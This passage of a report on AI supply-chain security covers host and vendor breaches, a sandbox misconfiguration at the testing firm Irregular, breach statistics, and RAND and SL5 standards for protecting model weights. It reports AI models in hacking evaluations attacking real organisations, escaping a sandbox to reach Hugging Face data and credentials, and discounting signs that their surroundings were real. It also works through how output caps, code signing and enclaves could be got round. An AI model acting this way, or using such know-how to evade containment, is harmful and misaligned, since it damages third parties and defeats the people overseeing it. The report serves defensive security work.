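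Fireworks was still able to give Notion the affected dataset four days after the deletion on 4 November, so a copy must have survived. Keeping one is reasonable, because investigators need the evidence to establish what an intruder took. But a customer that tells a host to delete everything should know that the host may keep copies as evidence, and should ask who can read them.

The table starts on the day Notion was notified, not the day of the theft. If Notion's data was taken in the second breach, nine days passed before Fireworks notified the company. If it was taken in the first, the delay was at least 27 days from the discovery on 6 October. David notes that none of the companies' statements confirm that a single intrusion caused the losses at Uber, Cursor and Notion.

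### What this means for hosts of closed models

The Fireworks breach affected evaluation jobs, billing records and development machines. Fireworks says it found no impact on its inference product, which answers customers' requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). The case does not show that criminals can steal from a host the weights of a closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights private, as Anthropic does with Claude.

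That would be reassuring, since a host of closed models keeps the weights in its serving systems. But Fireworks had also reported no evidence of access to models or datasets in October, and had to correct this a month later. The weights may also not stay in the serving systems, because engineers who want a model to run faster, or on a new kind of chip, need to test it, and would naturally do so on a development machine. A developer that gives its weights to a host should therefore ask about every machine that can read them.

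Large cloud providers probably have better defences than a company founded in 2022, but they also face more capable attackers. The group that Fireworks blamed for the first breach wanted access it could sell, while a government might spend years trying to steal a frontier model's weights.

The main difference is that nobody can recall stolen weights. Notion responded overnight, about as fast as anyone could ask for, but that would not have helped a developer whose weights an intruder had already copied. Good incident notices are therefore much less useful to a company that has given a host its weights than to one that has given the host only keys.

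### Irregular's test environments

Developers hire Irregular to find out how well their models can hack. In a test, the model works in a sandbox, a closed environment with imitation systems to attack. The tester wants the model to attack as effectively as it can, so the sandbox has to contain it.

In May, a gap in Irregular's containment gave its machines live internet access, although the models had been told there was none. Models that were supposed to attack imitation targets reached real ones. OpenAI's model compromised a website that happened to share its name with the target in Irregular's exercise.

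A test environment for hacking has to keep the model in, whereas most segmentation is meant to keep intruders out. The usual method is to block all outgoing connections except those the test needs. With that rule in place, a model that tried to attack the wrong target would have received an error.

Irregular's spokesperson stressed that no model had escaped from a sandbox and that the incidents did not involve "a sophisticated cyber action", Martin (2026) reported on 7 August in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Martin points out that this fits poorly with Anthropic's account, in which one of its models went to "extensive lengths". The two descriptions may refer to different things. Reaching the internet took no skill, because the connection was open, but what the model did there may have taken considerable skill.

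There is a similar disagreement about how much to blame the models. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that a model that attacks aggressively in what it believes is an exercise is doing what the exercise requires. Anthropic was harder on its own models, concluding in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. If Anthropic is right, better-behaved models would have done less harm, but they would still have had an unintended internet connection. A vendor's duty to prevent that should not depend on how the model behaves.

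### Who should have checked the connection

The developers describe the cause differently. OpenAI called it "a testing-environment misconfiguration", which suggests Irregular was at fault. According to Martin, Anthropic cited a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which implies that the blame was shared. But Constantin attributes that explanation to OpenAI, so it is not certain which company said what.

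The distinction could matter in a dispute over liability, because a misconfiguration is one company's mistake, while in a misunderstanding two companies had different beliefs about the same network and neither had tested them.

Irregular bears the main responsibility because it ran the environments and could inspect their settings, but the developers could easily have protected themselves. Before a test begins, someone can check for internet access by trying to open an ordinary website from inside the sandbox. A developer could have asked Irregular for the result of such a check or sent its own engineer to do it. The models' instructions stated as fact that there was no internet access, so whoever approved the instructions had good reason to confirm this.

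Irregular also did not tell the developers about the May incidents until late July. Either its monitoring was inadequate and it missed the outgoing connections in the meantime, or it noticed them and was slow to report them. A developer that serves its model to a tester through its own endpoint has a record of the model's output, so it may be able to spot such an incident without waiting for the tester.

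Irregular specializes in AI security and sells audits of other companies' systems. Its clients had more reason than most to trust their vendor, but the mistake still went unnoticed for about two months.

### Four disclosures in seven weeks

After Irregular had told the developers, each of them decided for itself when to tell the public.

| Developer | When it confirmed an incident | What its models had reached |
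|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 30 July | Three real organisations |
| OpenAI | By 7 August | A website |
| Meta | First week of August | An outside company's service |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies' systems |

Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, which brought its own total to four by 9 September.

On 7 August, Martin asked Irregular whether any other clients were affected. The spokesperson replied that the investigation was ongoing and that there were "no current open issues", but would not say what the second statement covered. Six weeks later, Google confirmed its incidents. Irregular then said that all four developers' cases were part of the same issue and that it had told the affected developers in late July. Irregular therefore probably knew about Google's case when it declined to answer Martin.

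In Irregular's defence, testing firms usually owe their clients confidentiality, and Irregular had told the companies that most needed to know. It also said in August that it was writing a paper on how to run such tests safely. It was Google that decided to wait until September.

The delay probably did little technical harm, because Anthropic's disclosure had already revealed the cause and other testers could check their own environments. It mainly obscured the scale of the problem, since for most of the summer the incidents looked like unrelated breakouts at competing companies. Constantin argues that this misled people, because one faulty test environment is evidence about how developers manage their suppliers more than about what their models can do.

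Less is known about how the owners of the affected systems were treated. None of the four companies Martin contacted would say whether any owners were considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch.

### Two incidents with other causes

Two other incidents became public that summer and are easy to confuse with Irregular's.

The first incident involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion in which an autonomous AI system reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the incident had occurred during its own evaluation of its models. According to Martin, the models had escaped from a sandboxed test environment. That environment was OpenAI's, so stricter duties for testing contractors would not have prevented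 the incident. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what had happened, and asked METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behavior.

The public learned of this case much sooner than of Irregular's because Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published its notice the same week. As the victim, it had no reason to wait for a tester and a developer to agree on what to say.

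In the second incident, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 acted against a real software project and its developers during an evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute had allowed internet access for this test, so checking the connection would not have revealed a problem. Preventing a repeat would require limits on what a model may do online during a test, or a person who monitors the model and can stop it.

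### Shared vendors as a common point of failure

Fireworks and Irregular each had one problem that affected several clients. At Fireworks, a thief with the company's internal credentials could enter more than one customer's account. Nobody stole anything from Irregular, but its environments for different clients had the same fault, so the same mistake happened four times.

When developers share a vendor, they are more likely to be hit by a failure in the same year, even if the risk to each developer is unchanged. Suppose that four developers each use a different testing firm, and that each firm has a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year. This figure is invented, as the real one is unknown for any vendor. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four developers are hit in the same year is 0.05 to the fourth power, or 1 in 160,000. If all four use the same firm,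 and any failure there affects every client, the chance is 1 in 20. The expected number of developers affected per year is 0.2 in both cases.

Sharing a vendor may also change the risk itself. A vendor with several famous clients, such as Mercor, is a more attractive target, but it can fix a mistake for all its clients and apply what it learns from one to the rest. Using more vendors also adds risk, because each one is another company whose access must be protected, and few firms can test a frontier model's hacking ability in any case.

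Most developers therefore have to work out how to make a shared vendor safer. For a company like Fireworks, the most useful step is to separate clients so that no single credential opens several accounts. Separation alone would not have helped Irregular's clients, because four separate environments with the same fault would all still have been exposed. Each client would have had to check its own environment. The first to find the fault could then have protected the other three, provided that Irregular had told them immediately.

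## Breach statistics: how often third parties are the way in

Yearly surveys partly show how common vendor breaches are, which case reports cannot do. Verizon, a US telecoms company, runs one with data from almost a hundred organisations, including investigators, insurers and police forces. Third parties played a part in 15 per cent of the breaches in its *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report*, 30 per cent in the 2025 edition and 48 per cent in the 2026 edition.

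Verizon counts much more than break-ins at vendors, and its sample changes every year, so these figures do not mean that vendors' security is three times worse than it was.

| Edition | Breaches studied | Third party involved | First way in: exploited software flaw | First way in: stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | More than 10,000 | 15% | About 15% | 31% |
| 2025 | More than 12,000 | 30% | 20% | 22% |
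| 2026 | More than 22,000 | 48% | 31% | 13% |

The last two columns leave out breaches caused by employees' mistakes or misconduct, and their 2024 figures use the method Verizon adopted in 2025. The 2026 edition covers 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025, so it includes none of this year's incidents.

### What Verizon counts as third-party involvement

Verizon's third-party category combines three kinds of breach. In the first, a vendor holds a company's data, and attackers either break into the vendor or log in to the company's account there. In the second, attackers use a vendor's connection or credentials to get into the company's own systems. In the third, attackers get into the company through software it bought, because someone has tampered with it or because it has a flaw.

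Counting software flaws makes the measure very broad. If a hospital leaves its firewall unpatched for a year and criminals exploit the flaw, Verizon counts it as a third-party breach, even if the firewall's maker published a fix on the first day. When Verizon introduced the measure in 2024, it called this part of the definition "controversial" and defended it by arguing that customers suffer most from a software maker's poor quality control. But customers often have plenty of time to act. Verizon found that 80 per cent of the known flaws that attackers were exploiting almost every day had entered the public catalogue before 2024.

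The definition has stayed essentially the same since 2024, so it does not explain the rise. Growth in exploited software flaws explains much of it. In the 2026 edition, attackers first got in through such flaws in 31 per cent of about 20,000 breaches, which is roughly 28 per cent of all the breaches studied. If all of these counted as third-party breaches, they would make up 28 of the 48 percentage points. The same calculation for the 2025 edition gives 16 of 30. On this estimate, other third-party breaches grew from about 14 to 20 per cent of all breaches, a much smaller increase than the overall rise from 30 to 48 per cent. The estimate is rough because some victims wrote the flawed software themselves and some attackers exploit a flaw only after getting in another way.

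The industry figures in Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) fit this explanation. In healthcare, 20 per cent of breaches began with an exploited flaw and 32 per cent involved a third party. In manufacturing, the figures were 38 and 61 per cent. Finance and education fell between the two on both measures. The summary does not list AI developers as an industry. Because third-party involvement ranges from 32 to 61 per cent among other industries, the overall figure of 48 per cent is a poor guide to AI developers' risk.

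### Why the share can rise without vendors getting worse

The third-party share also depends on which other breaches are in the sample. Suppose a survey has 1,000 breaches, 300 of which involve a third party. Its staff then find a list of 346 companies that one criminal group attacked through a single vendor, and count each company as a separate breach. The third-party share rises from 30 to 48 per cent, although only one more vendor has failed.

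Something like this probably affected the 2026 edition. Verizon says it greatly expanded its bulk collection of data on large public extortion and espionage campaigns and on ransomware groups, which lock or steal a victim's files and demand payment. The year before, it had used only a sample of its ransomware data so that it would not outweigh the rest of the data. Nobody outside Verizon can tell how much of the rise comes from the new data.

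The share would also go up if companies got better at stopping other attacks or used more vendors. Verizon points to growing reliance on outside services and software. Using more vendors raises a company's total risk from them, even if each vendor is as safe as before.

In an appendix to the 2026 edition, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers against treating Verizon's percentages as probabilities. An attack appears in the data only if it succeeded, someone noticed it, and one of Verizon's contributors received a report of it. The 48 per cent is therefore a share of known breaches, not the chance that a company will suffer a breach or that a particular vendor will cause one.

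This selection probably overrepresents third-party breaches by criminals, because extortion groups name victims to pressure them and a vendor that loses many customers' data has to notify many people. Like the case reports, the count is likely to miss secret theft by intelligence services. Slow detection also keeps other breaches out of the count, at least for a time. The mean time to identify and contain a breach was 247 days in IBM's 2026 study, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI, Helping Push the Average Cost of a Data* (2026). Many intrusions from the second half of Verizon's year could have been discovered too late for its report.

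### How slowly vendors fix known weaknesses

The 2026 edition also has data on vendors' security, whether or not they had been breached. A firm that monitors vendors for their customers gave Verizon records from inside the vendors' cloud accounts, showing which weaknesses the firm had found and when the vendors fixed them.

Vendors fixed half of the problems with missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication within about a month. After that, progress nearly stopped, and about 32 per cent of the problems stayed open. Only 23 per cent of the vendors fixed all of theirs. The other 77 per cent did not necessarily lack multi-factor authentication, since one forgotten account is enough to put a vendor in that group.

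Vendors took almost eight months to fix half of their weak passwords and excessive permissions, much longer than for problems with multi-factor authentication. However, this result is based on 354 records, compared with 7,513 for multi-factor authentication. Verizon suggests the difference arises because everyone agrees that multi-factor authentication should be on, while someone has to work out what each account needs before deciding whether a permission is excessive. If a contract requires "least privilege" but doesn't say who reviews permissions and how often, that work doesn't get done.

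These vendors may well be better than average, because a customer was paying someone to watch them. A vendor that has not fixed a login problem after a month or two is likely to leave it open indefinitely, so a developer should ask for proof of the repair by a set date.

In a separate dataset, 37 per cent of organisations had multi-factor authentication switched off for at least one administrator account on a rented cloud platform. The figure was 14 per cent on Snowflake, a data storage service whose customers had suffered a well-known wave of account thefts. Verizon attributes the lower figure to customers learning from the thefts, which is plausible, but it gives no Snowflake figure from before them.

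### Why the AI cases involve so many stolen credentials

Exploiting flaws is now the most common way attackers first get in, at 31 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for stolen credentials. In the AI cases of 2026, stolen credentials appear to have been more common. Stolen keys or tokens caused most of the damage at LiteLLM, Fireworks and Cursor, and people reportedly reached Mythos using someone else's access.

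Part of the gap comes from the way Verizon counts. The 13 per cent covers only breaches in which stolen credentials were the first step that investigators could identify. In 2026 Verizon also began to list pretexting separately, in which an attacker talks someone into helping, for example by phoning an IT help desk and posing as an employee. Under the old counting method, the credential figure would have been 16 per cent. Stolen credentials appear at some stage in 39 per cent of breaches, more than any other method.

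Under Verizon's rules, the March attack on LiteLLM's users might not count as a credential attack because it began with malicious software, even though that software's only purpose was to steal credentials. Conversely, Fireworks' first breach looks like a credential attack because nobody has explained how the intruder got the credentials. Verizon notes that investigators often can't trace a breach back past the use of credentials, which may have come from an earlier phishing attack nobody noticed.

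There is probably a real difference too. Many exploited flaws are in internet-connected equipment that a company runs itself, such as the devices through which employees log in from home. AI vendors keep much of what is worth stealing in cloud services, where the cloud provider does a large part of the patching and anyone with a valid key can get in. Consistent with this, Verizon attributed many of the well-publicised 2025 breaches at cloud-based vendors to missing multi-factor authentication, credentials that nobody had replaced, or accounts with too many permissions.

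AI vendors need to keep up with patching, even if a handful of public cases might suggest otherwise. An inference provider runs a lot of software on its own machines, and companies in general are slow to update theirs. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack, and the median time to do so rose from 32 to 43 days. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that its data predates the latest frontier models. Attackers can use those models to find flaws faster.

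### Mixpanel and OpenAI

An earlier incident at an AI supplier shows that a breach can matter even when no credentials are lost. Mixpanel, an analytics company, recorded how people used the website where OpenAI's API customers manage their accounts. Apostol's *Mixpanel Breach Exposes Limited OpenAI API User Analytics Data* reports, based on a company statement, that attackers got in by sending Mixpanel's staff deceptive text messages.

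| | Mixpanel and OpenAI, November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Entry point | Text-message phishing of Mixpanel's staff |
| Data reached | Names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details, and user or organisation IDs |
| Not reached | Prompts, outputs, passwords, API keys and payment details |
| Noticed | 8 November (the phishing) and 9 November (the intrusion) |
| Affected data given to OpenAI | 25 November |

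All Things How's *OpenAI severs Mixpanel over breach that exposed API user data* gives the date of the phishing, and OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) gives the rest of the timeline. OpenAI does not say when the attacker got in, so the time Mixpanel took to notice is unknown. OpenAI received the stolen dataset 16 days after Mixpanel discovered the intrusion. Notion waited six days for its final dataset from Fireworks.

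The stolen details could not open anyone's account, but they identify people who hold OpenAI API keys and include enough information to make a fake message from OpenAI look real. OpenAI warned its users about such messages, stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its vendors and raised its requirements for all of them. An analytics supplier can count clicks without customers' names and email addresses. If OpenAI had sent only random identifiers, the stolen data would have been far less useful.

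### Leaked keys and stolen access to models

Security companies call the theft and resale of access to AI models "LLMjacking", after large language models (LLMs), or "token jacking". The practice was already visible in the 2024 edition of Verizon's breach report, for which Verizon searched criminal forums for posts that mentioned generative AI alongside common types of attack. It found only about 100 in two years, and most concerned the sale of accounts on commercial AI services or tools for making pornographic fakes.

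The trade seems to have grown since. Unit 42, the team that investigated the Fireworks breach, reports a rising number of cases with "staggering financial losses". It blames the high price of computing power, confusing billing, and services that by default let a customer's usage grow without limit. Unit 42 sells help with such incidents, so its impression of growth is weaker evidence than a count would be. Its explanation suggests that a spending limit on every key would be a simple protection.

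Keys often leak because programmers leave them in code that anyone can read. The 2025 edition analysed 441,780 credentials that scanners had found in public code. In a set of 141 cases, owners took a median of 94 days to deal with the leak. Thieves are far quicker than that. LiteLLM published malware twice in 2026, and after the second malicious release, on 21 October, the attacker was testing stolen credentials within about four and a half hours. A rule that vendors must replace their keys every 90 days would do little against an attacker that fast, because keys would have to expire within an hour or so.

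A stolen key to a widely available model usually costs the account holder money, but the theft is more serious if the key opens a restricted model. Criminals who resell access test each stolen key to see which models it opens. If a key belongs to an early-access partner, a group that only wanted free computing power could end up selling access to a model its developer had decided not to release.

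### The risk from fifty vendors

A developer has many vendors, so a small risk from each can add up to a large one. Suppose it has 50 vendors, and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of a breach that matters to the developer. The 2 per cent is an assumption, since no survey measures this rate. If the breaches are independent, the chance that no vendor has such a breach in a given year is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 64 per cent.

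The answer depends heavily on the assumed risk per vendor. At 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one breach is 22 per cent, and at 5 per cent it is 92 per cent. Halving the number of vendors helps about as much as halving the risk at each one, since either brings the 64 per cent chance down to about 40 per cent. Removing a vendor's access is often easier than improving its security, so a developer should first check which of the 50 still need access.

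The weaker assumption is that the vendors' breaches are independent. If all 50 vendors rely on the same sub-vendor, such as a hosting company, and half of each vendor's 2 per cent risk comes from it, the sub-vendor has a 1 per cent chance of a failure that hits all 50 at once. Each vendor also has a separate 1 per cent chance of its own breach.

| | Independent vendors | Shared sub-vendor |
|---|---|---|
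| Expected number of vendors breached per year | 1 | About 1 |
| Chance of at least one breach | 64% | 40% |
| Chance of ten or more in one year | About 1 in 20 million | About 1 in 100 |

The shared sub-vendor makes a year without any breach more likely, because more of the breaches happen at the same time. It also makes a simultaneous breach of many vendors, which a developer could otherwise safely ignore, likely enough to plan for. A security team that can investigate one vendor breach at a time would have to cancel the credentials of 50 vendors in the same week, while all of them were asking the sub-vendor what had been taken.

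Real attacks have spread this way. In the 2025 Drift attack, thieves entered the Salesforce records of companies including Google, Cisco and Zscaler. A few months later, the same criminals broke into Gainsight, whose software also connects to Salesforce, and through it reached the records of 285 more customers, according to Verizon. The simple sum also leaves out breaches that lead to other breaches, as when credentials stolen through Trivy let attackers poison LiteLLM.

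To find these connections, a developer has to ask each vendor which hosting companies, software libraries and connected applications it depends on, and look for names that keep coming up. A list of the developer's own vendors does not show them.

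## Expert standards: separating the weights, vetting people and binding subcontractors

Once a developer knows which companies it depends on, it has to decide what to require of them. Two documents give the most detailed advice about protecting model weights. In 2024, RAND described five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a draft standard for the highest level.

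Both documents deal mainly with developers' own buildings and networks. Some of their rules would also work well for a cloud provider, and a few for data contractors and testers. The strictest rules suit a model that its developer uses only internally. A cloud provider that followed them could not sell the model to the public.

### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five groups by skill, money and staff, and sets out the security level needed to stop each group. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

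| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor authentication, a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, security reviews of vendors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few copies, interfaces that make copying hard, two people to approve sensitive code |
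| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Separate machines for the weights, a hardware limit on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network |

RAND's researchers began with 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. Experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack was for each group of attackers. The researchers then generally assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the attack it blocks. Eight of the 38 attacks seemed feasible only for state-backed groups, so a company that worries only about criminals can ignore them.

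The higher levels also require more independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 requires two, SL4 four and SL5 eight, because states have stocks of software flaws that nobody else knows about.

RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which even SL2 forbids.

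RAND's rules for vendors also get stricter at higher levels. At SL2, the developer's security team reviews every new vendor. At SL3, any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must have security "commensurate" with the developer's own, and no third-party service may have access to the weights. A literal reading would rule out Amazon Bedrock, where AWS runs its own copy of Claude in accounts that Anthropic can't enter. But SL3 also lets a developer store weights with a cloud provider, on machines that no other customer uses. The researchers may have meant that a cloud provider can hold the weights as long as it can't read them. For SL4, they doubted that a standard cloud service could provide enough isolation but thought a specially built one might.

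### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft SL5 standard to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They expect developers to need this protection when they come close to automating their own AI research, because a model would then be worth more for doing research than as a product. The draft therefore covers training, research and internal use, but not offering models to the public. It adds to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. This first version includes only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips.

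All the work takes place on a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. The network can join several sites, including offices far from the data centre. Each link between sites runs through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Every room with access to the network must meet rules based on those for US intelligence facilities. These rooms have radio shielding, no wireless devices and, except where safety codes require them, no windows. Only authorized people can enter, through a pair of interlocking doors.

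The weight enclaves sit inside this network and contain only the machines that have to read the weights for training, inference, fine-tuning or research into how the model works internally. Most researchers work outside the enclaves and send requests to the model, so an intruder who takes over one of their computers can query the model but can't open the weight file.

An enclave runs only programs on an approved list. Each program must first be tested and cryptographically signed, and the AI chips must not run unsigned code. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside the enclave. When the model writes code for an experiment, that code runs in a confined environment outside the enclave.

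Signing has two weaknesses. First, an attacker might be able to leak data by running several approved programs, each harmless alone, in a particular order. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip check the order, or allowing only larger blocks of code that someone has verified as a whole. Second, a signature is only as reliable as the process behind it. In LiteLLM's second compromise, in October 2026, the company's own release system signed the malicious version.

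Two people must therefore approve critical operations, and for operations on the weights at least one of them must have the highest personnel clearance. One way to prevent either from acting alone is to split a cryptographic key between them. No administrator should be able to switch the rule off, as the intruder at LiteLLM did with the owner's token. RAND's SL4 adds a delay of about 24 hours before a change to the code that handles the weights takes effect. Without the delay, a thief with two employees' computers could propose and approve a malicious change overnight.

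### How long a theft would take through a narrow exit

The draft also requires hardware to cap how fast data can leave an enclave, so the cap should hold even if an intruder controls all the software. This relies on the weights being much larger than any data that legitimately has to leave.

If the weights take up 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits) and the exit carries 1 megabit per second, copying them out takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days, even if nothing else uses the exit.

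The draft doesn't specify the size of the cap. RAND's example for SL4 is much stricter, at 5 per cent of the weights' size per year across all connections. For this model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or an average of about 25 kilobits per second.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 megabit per second | At 5% of the weights per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights, at 16 bits each | 2 terabytes | 185 days | 20 years |
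| All the weights, cut to 4 bits each | 500 gigabytes | 46 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy | 125 gigabytes | 12 days | 15 months |

The smaller copies matter because, according to RAND, models still perform decently at 4 bits per weight. Many models also consist of specialised parts, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth the size of the file. Under the 5 per cent limit, that assumption reduces the allowance to 10 gigabytes a year. At that rate, the smallest copy in the table would take more than 12 years to transfer.

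Choosing a limit is hard, and RAND's examples for SL3 conflict. One limits total output to less than 1 per cent of the weights per year, which is under 10 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model. Another gives each approved researcher 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. Together, those accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 per cent of the model.

Slowing a leak also helps only if someone notices it before the copy is complete. Companies in IBM's 2026 study took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, longer than the 185 days a full copy would take. If a developer keeps copies of the weights in three enclaves, each with its own 1-megabit exit, a thief with access to all three can take a third of the weights from each and finish in 62 days. The thief would still have to get the copy out of the isolated network around the enclaves.

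The cap does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, and a drive that holds this model's 2 terabytes fits in a pocket. Thiergart and colleagues rely on encrypted drives to move data between enclaves when a transfer is too big for the exit, which makes the people who carry them obvious targets. RAND's SL5 rules generally allow only devices that hold less than a hundredth of the weights, so a thief would need more than 100 of them to take this model.

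The cap also does not protect the model's outputs. One megabit per second can carry about 20,000 English words a second, or 1.8 billion a day, which is plenty of material for training an imitation. To counter imitation, RAND recommends limiting requests from each credential and looking for suspicious patterns across many accounts. Training methods can leak even more easily. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

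RAND's experts disagreed about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. How disruptive a limit is depends heavily on the kind of work. A limit of 20,000 words a second is generous for a laboratory whose staff read the model's answers, but a public service that writes 50 words a second for each customer would reach it with about 400 customers at once. Compressing the text would allow several times as many, but a large cloud provider would still need far more.

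### Five personnel levels and an escort for everyone else

Much of this protection fails if an insider cooperates with the thief, which the insider may do unknowingly. RAND points out that a foreign agent can pose as anyone, for example as a company that pays an employee to try its new product.

The draft standard assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to what the person can reach.

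| Level | What the person agrees to | Checks and access |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A standard confidentiality agreement and monitoring | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs | Closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Giving notice of travel, two-person approval | Interviews with the person and with references |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians of the weights, restrictions after leaving | The same interviews, intensive monitoring, unescorted entry |

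Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. RAND's SL3 is stricter on this point, with extensive screening every six months for anyone who can access the weights or other sensitive systems.

Screening is easier when few people need it. Under RAND's SL3, 100 people could run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 could work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 could make copies. Some of RAND's experts wanted access cut to the low tens, while others thought that was unnecessary or impossible.

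Only people with SenL-5 may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorized people must be present. Everyone else, including all vendors, needs a SenL-5 escort the whole time, and the company logs what they do. This is expensive because a week has 168 hours, so keeping one escort available around the clock takes at least five people working 40-hour weeks.

The rule is especially awkward in a rented data centre, where the cloud provider's technicians run the building. Either the provider gets some of its staff vetted to SenL-5, or the developer's employees have to accompany the technicians. A developer that wants either arrangement should settle it before the provider builds the site.

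### Binding the suppliers' suppliers

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to keep an inventory of suppliers, rank them by how much damage each could do, and continuously assess all of them against the same baseline. Before accepting AI chips, the developer would test a sample to check that the security features work. Staff at outside hardware firms would also be assigned sensitivity levels.

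The draft includes a flow-down clause and also extends the developer's checks to fourth- and fifth-party suppliers, meaning its vendors' suppliers and the companies that supply them. The March 2026 attacks followed such a chain. For a developer that bought training data from Mercor, LiteLLM was a fourth party and the scanner Trivy was a fifth.

Flow-down clauses would probably not have prevented those attacks, because such clauses work only where there is a contract. Programmers can install LiteLLM without signing anything, and the maker of a free tool has promised its users very little. For such software, a developer has to put the duty on the vendor that installs it. The vendor can agree to install only fixed versions, run them away from sensitive data and limit the credentials on the machine where they run.

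Even with a contract, each company has to check the one below it. A developer might have the right to audit its vendor but not to enter the sub-vendor's building. A flow-down clause is therefore much stronger if it also requires the sub-vendor to give evidence of compliance directly to the developer, and to report incidents to the developer without waiting for the vendor.

The draft also recommends using several suppliers for critical parts. This makes theft less likely only if an attacker has to get past more than one of them. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious failure. If traffic has to pass through encryption devices from two suppliers, an attacker needs both to fail, and the chance of that is 1 in 400. Giving a second hosting company a full copy of the weights protects against an outage but makes theft more likely, because an attacker needs only one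 of the two companies to fail, and the chance of that is almost 1 in 10.

### Which rules suit which vendor

Neither document sorts its rules by type of vendor. The table applies them according to what each kind of firm holds.

| Rule | Cloud provider | Data contractor | Outside tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight enclave | Yes, on machines no other customer uses | No, it has no weights | Only for white-box tests |
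| Cap on outgoing data | For internal use, not for public service | No | Yes, as a quota for results |
| Approved code only | Yes | Rarely worth the cost | Partly, since testers need to improvise |
| Two-person approval | For copying weights or changing code that reads them | For exporting data in bulk | For removing test restrictions |
| Vetting and escorts | Full | Lower levels, for most staff | Full, when working on site |
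| Supplier assessment and flow-down | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A cloud provider that hosts a developer's training or internal research could follow nearly all of the rules, but one that sells access to the model can't, because it has to accept outside requests. RAND also recognized this gap and proposed a sealed, tamper-proof device that stores the weights, runs the model and has no function for releasing them. Such a device still needed development in 2024.

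For data contractors, the most useful rules concern people and information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's levels to training methods and found 44 ways to steal those methods. Fully vetting thousands of part-time specialists would be hard, so a contractor does better to divide the work until no single person sees much of the method. The developer also has to protect itself from the contractor's data, which might contain hidden instructions or examples meant to corrupt a model. Under the draft standard, the contractor's data stays in a physically separate area until it passes automated screening, and people review what the screening flags.

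Testers are the hardest to accommodate because they need to try unexpected things, while code for an enclave must be tested and signed in advance. One compromise is to let them work on site, with the model in the enclave and their own tools on a confined machine next to it. An isolated network would also have kept the models in Irregular's tests away from real companies.

Some requirements suit none of these firms. Only a chip designer can build a chip that keeps its memory hidden from the rest of the computer. Radio shielding in a contractor's offices would not help when its staff work from home.

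The rules most relevant to the incidents of 2026 come from RAND's lower security levels. SL2 includes frequently removing permissions that people and programs no longer need, and SL3 bans the kind of permanent access that LiteLLM's stolen publishing keys provided. Both rules suit every type of vendor and can be followed without constructing a new building.

### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough. A company can check public records and interview references, but it can't search intelligence files. Strict privacy laws in places such as California and Illinois may also prevent it from monitoring staff as closely as the draft requires. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that governments may have to help, through classified contracts or new legal powers. Vetting is even harder for vendors with staff in several countries, because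 the draft does not yet explain how to screen people outside the United States to the same standard.

The authors are also unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If no one can, the main alternative for large transfers is to carry drives between sites.

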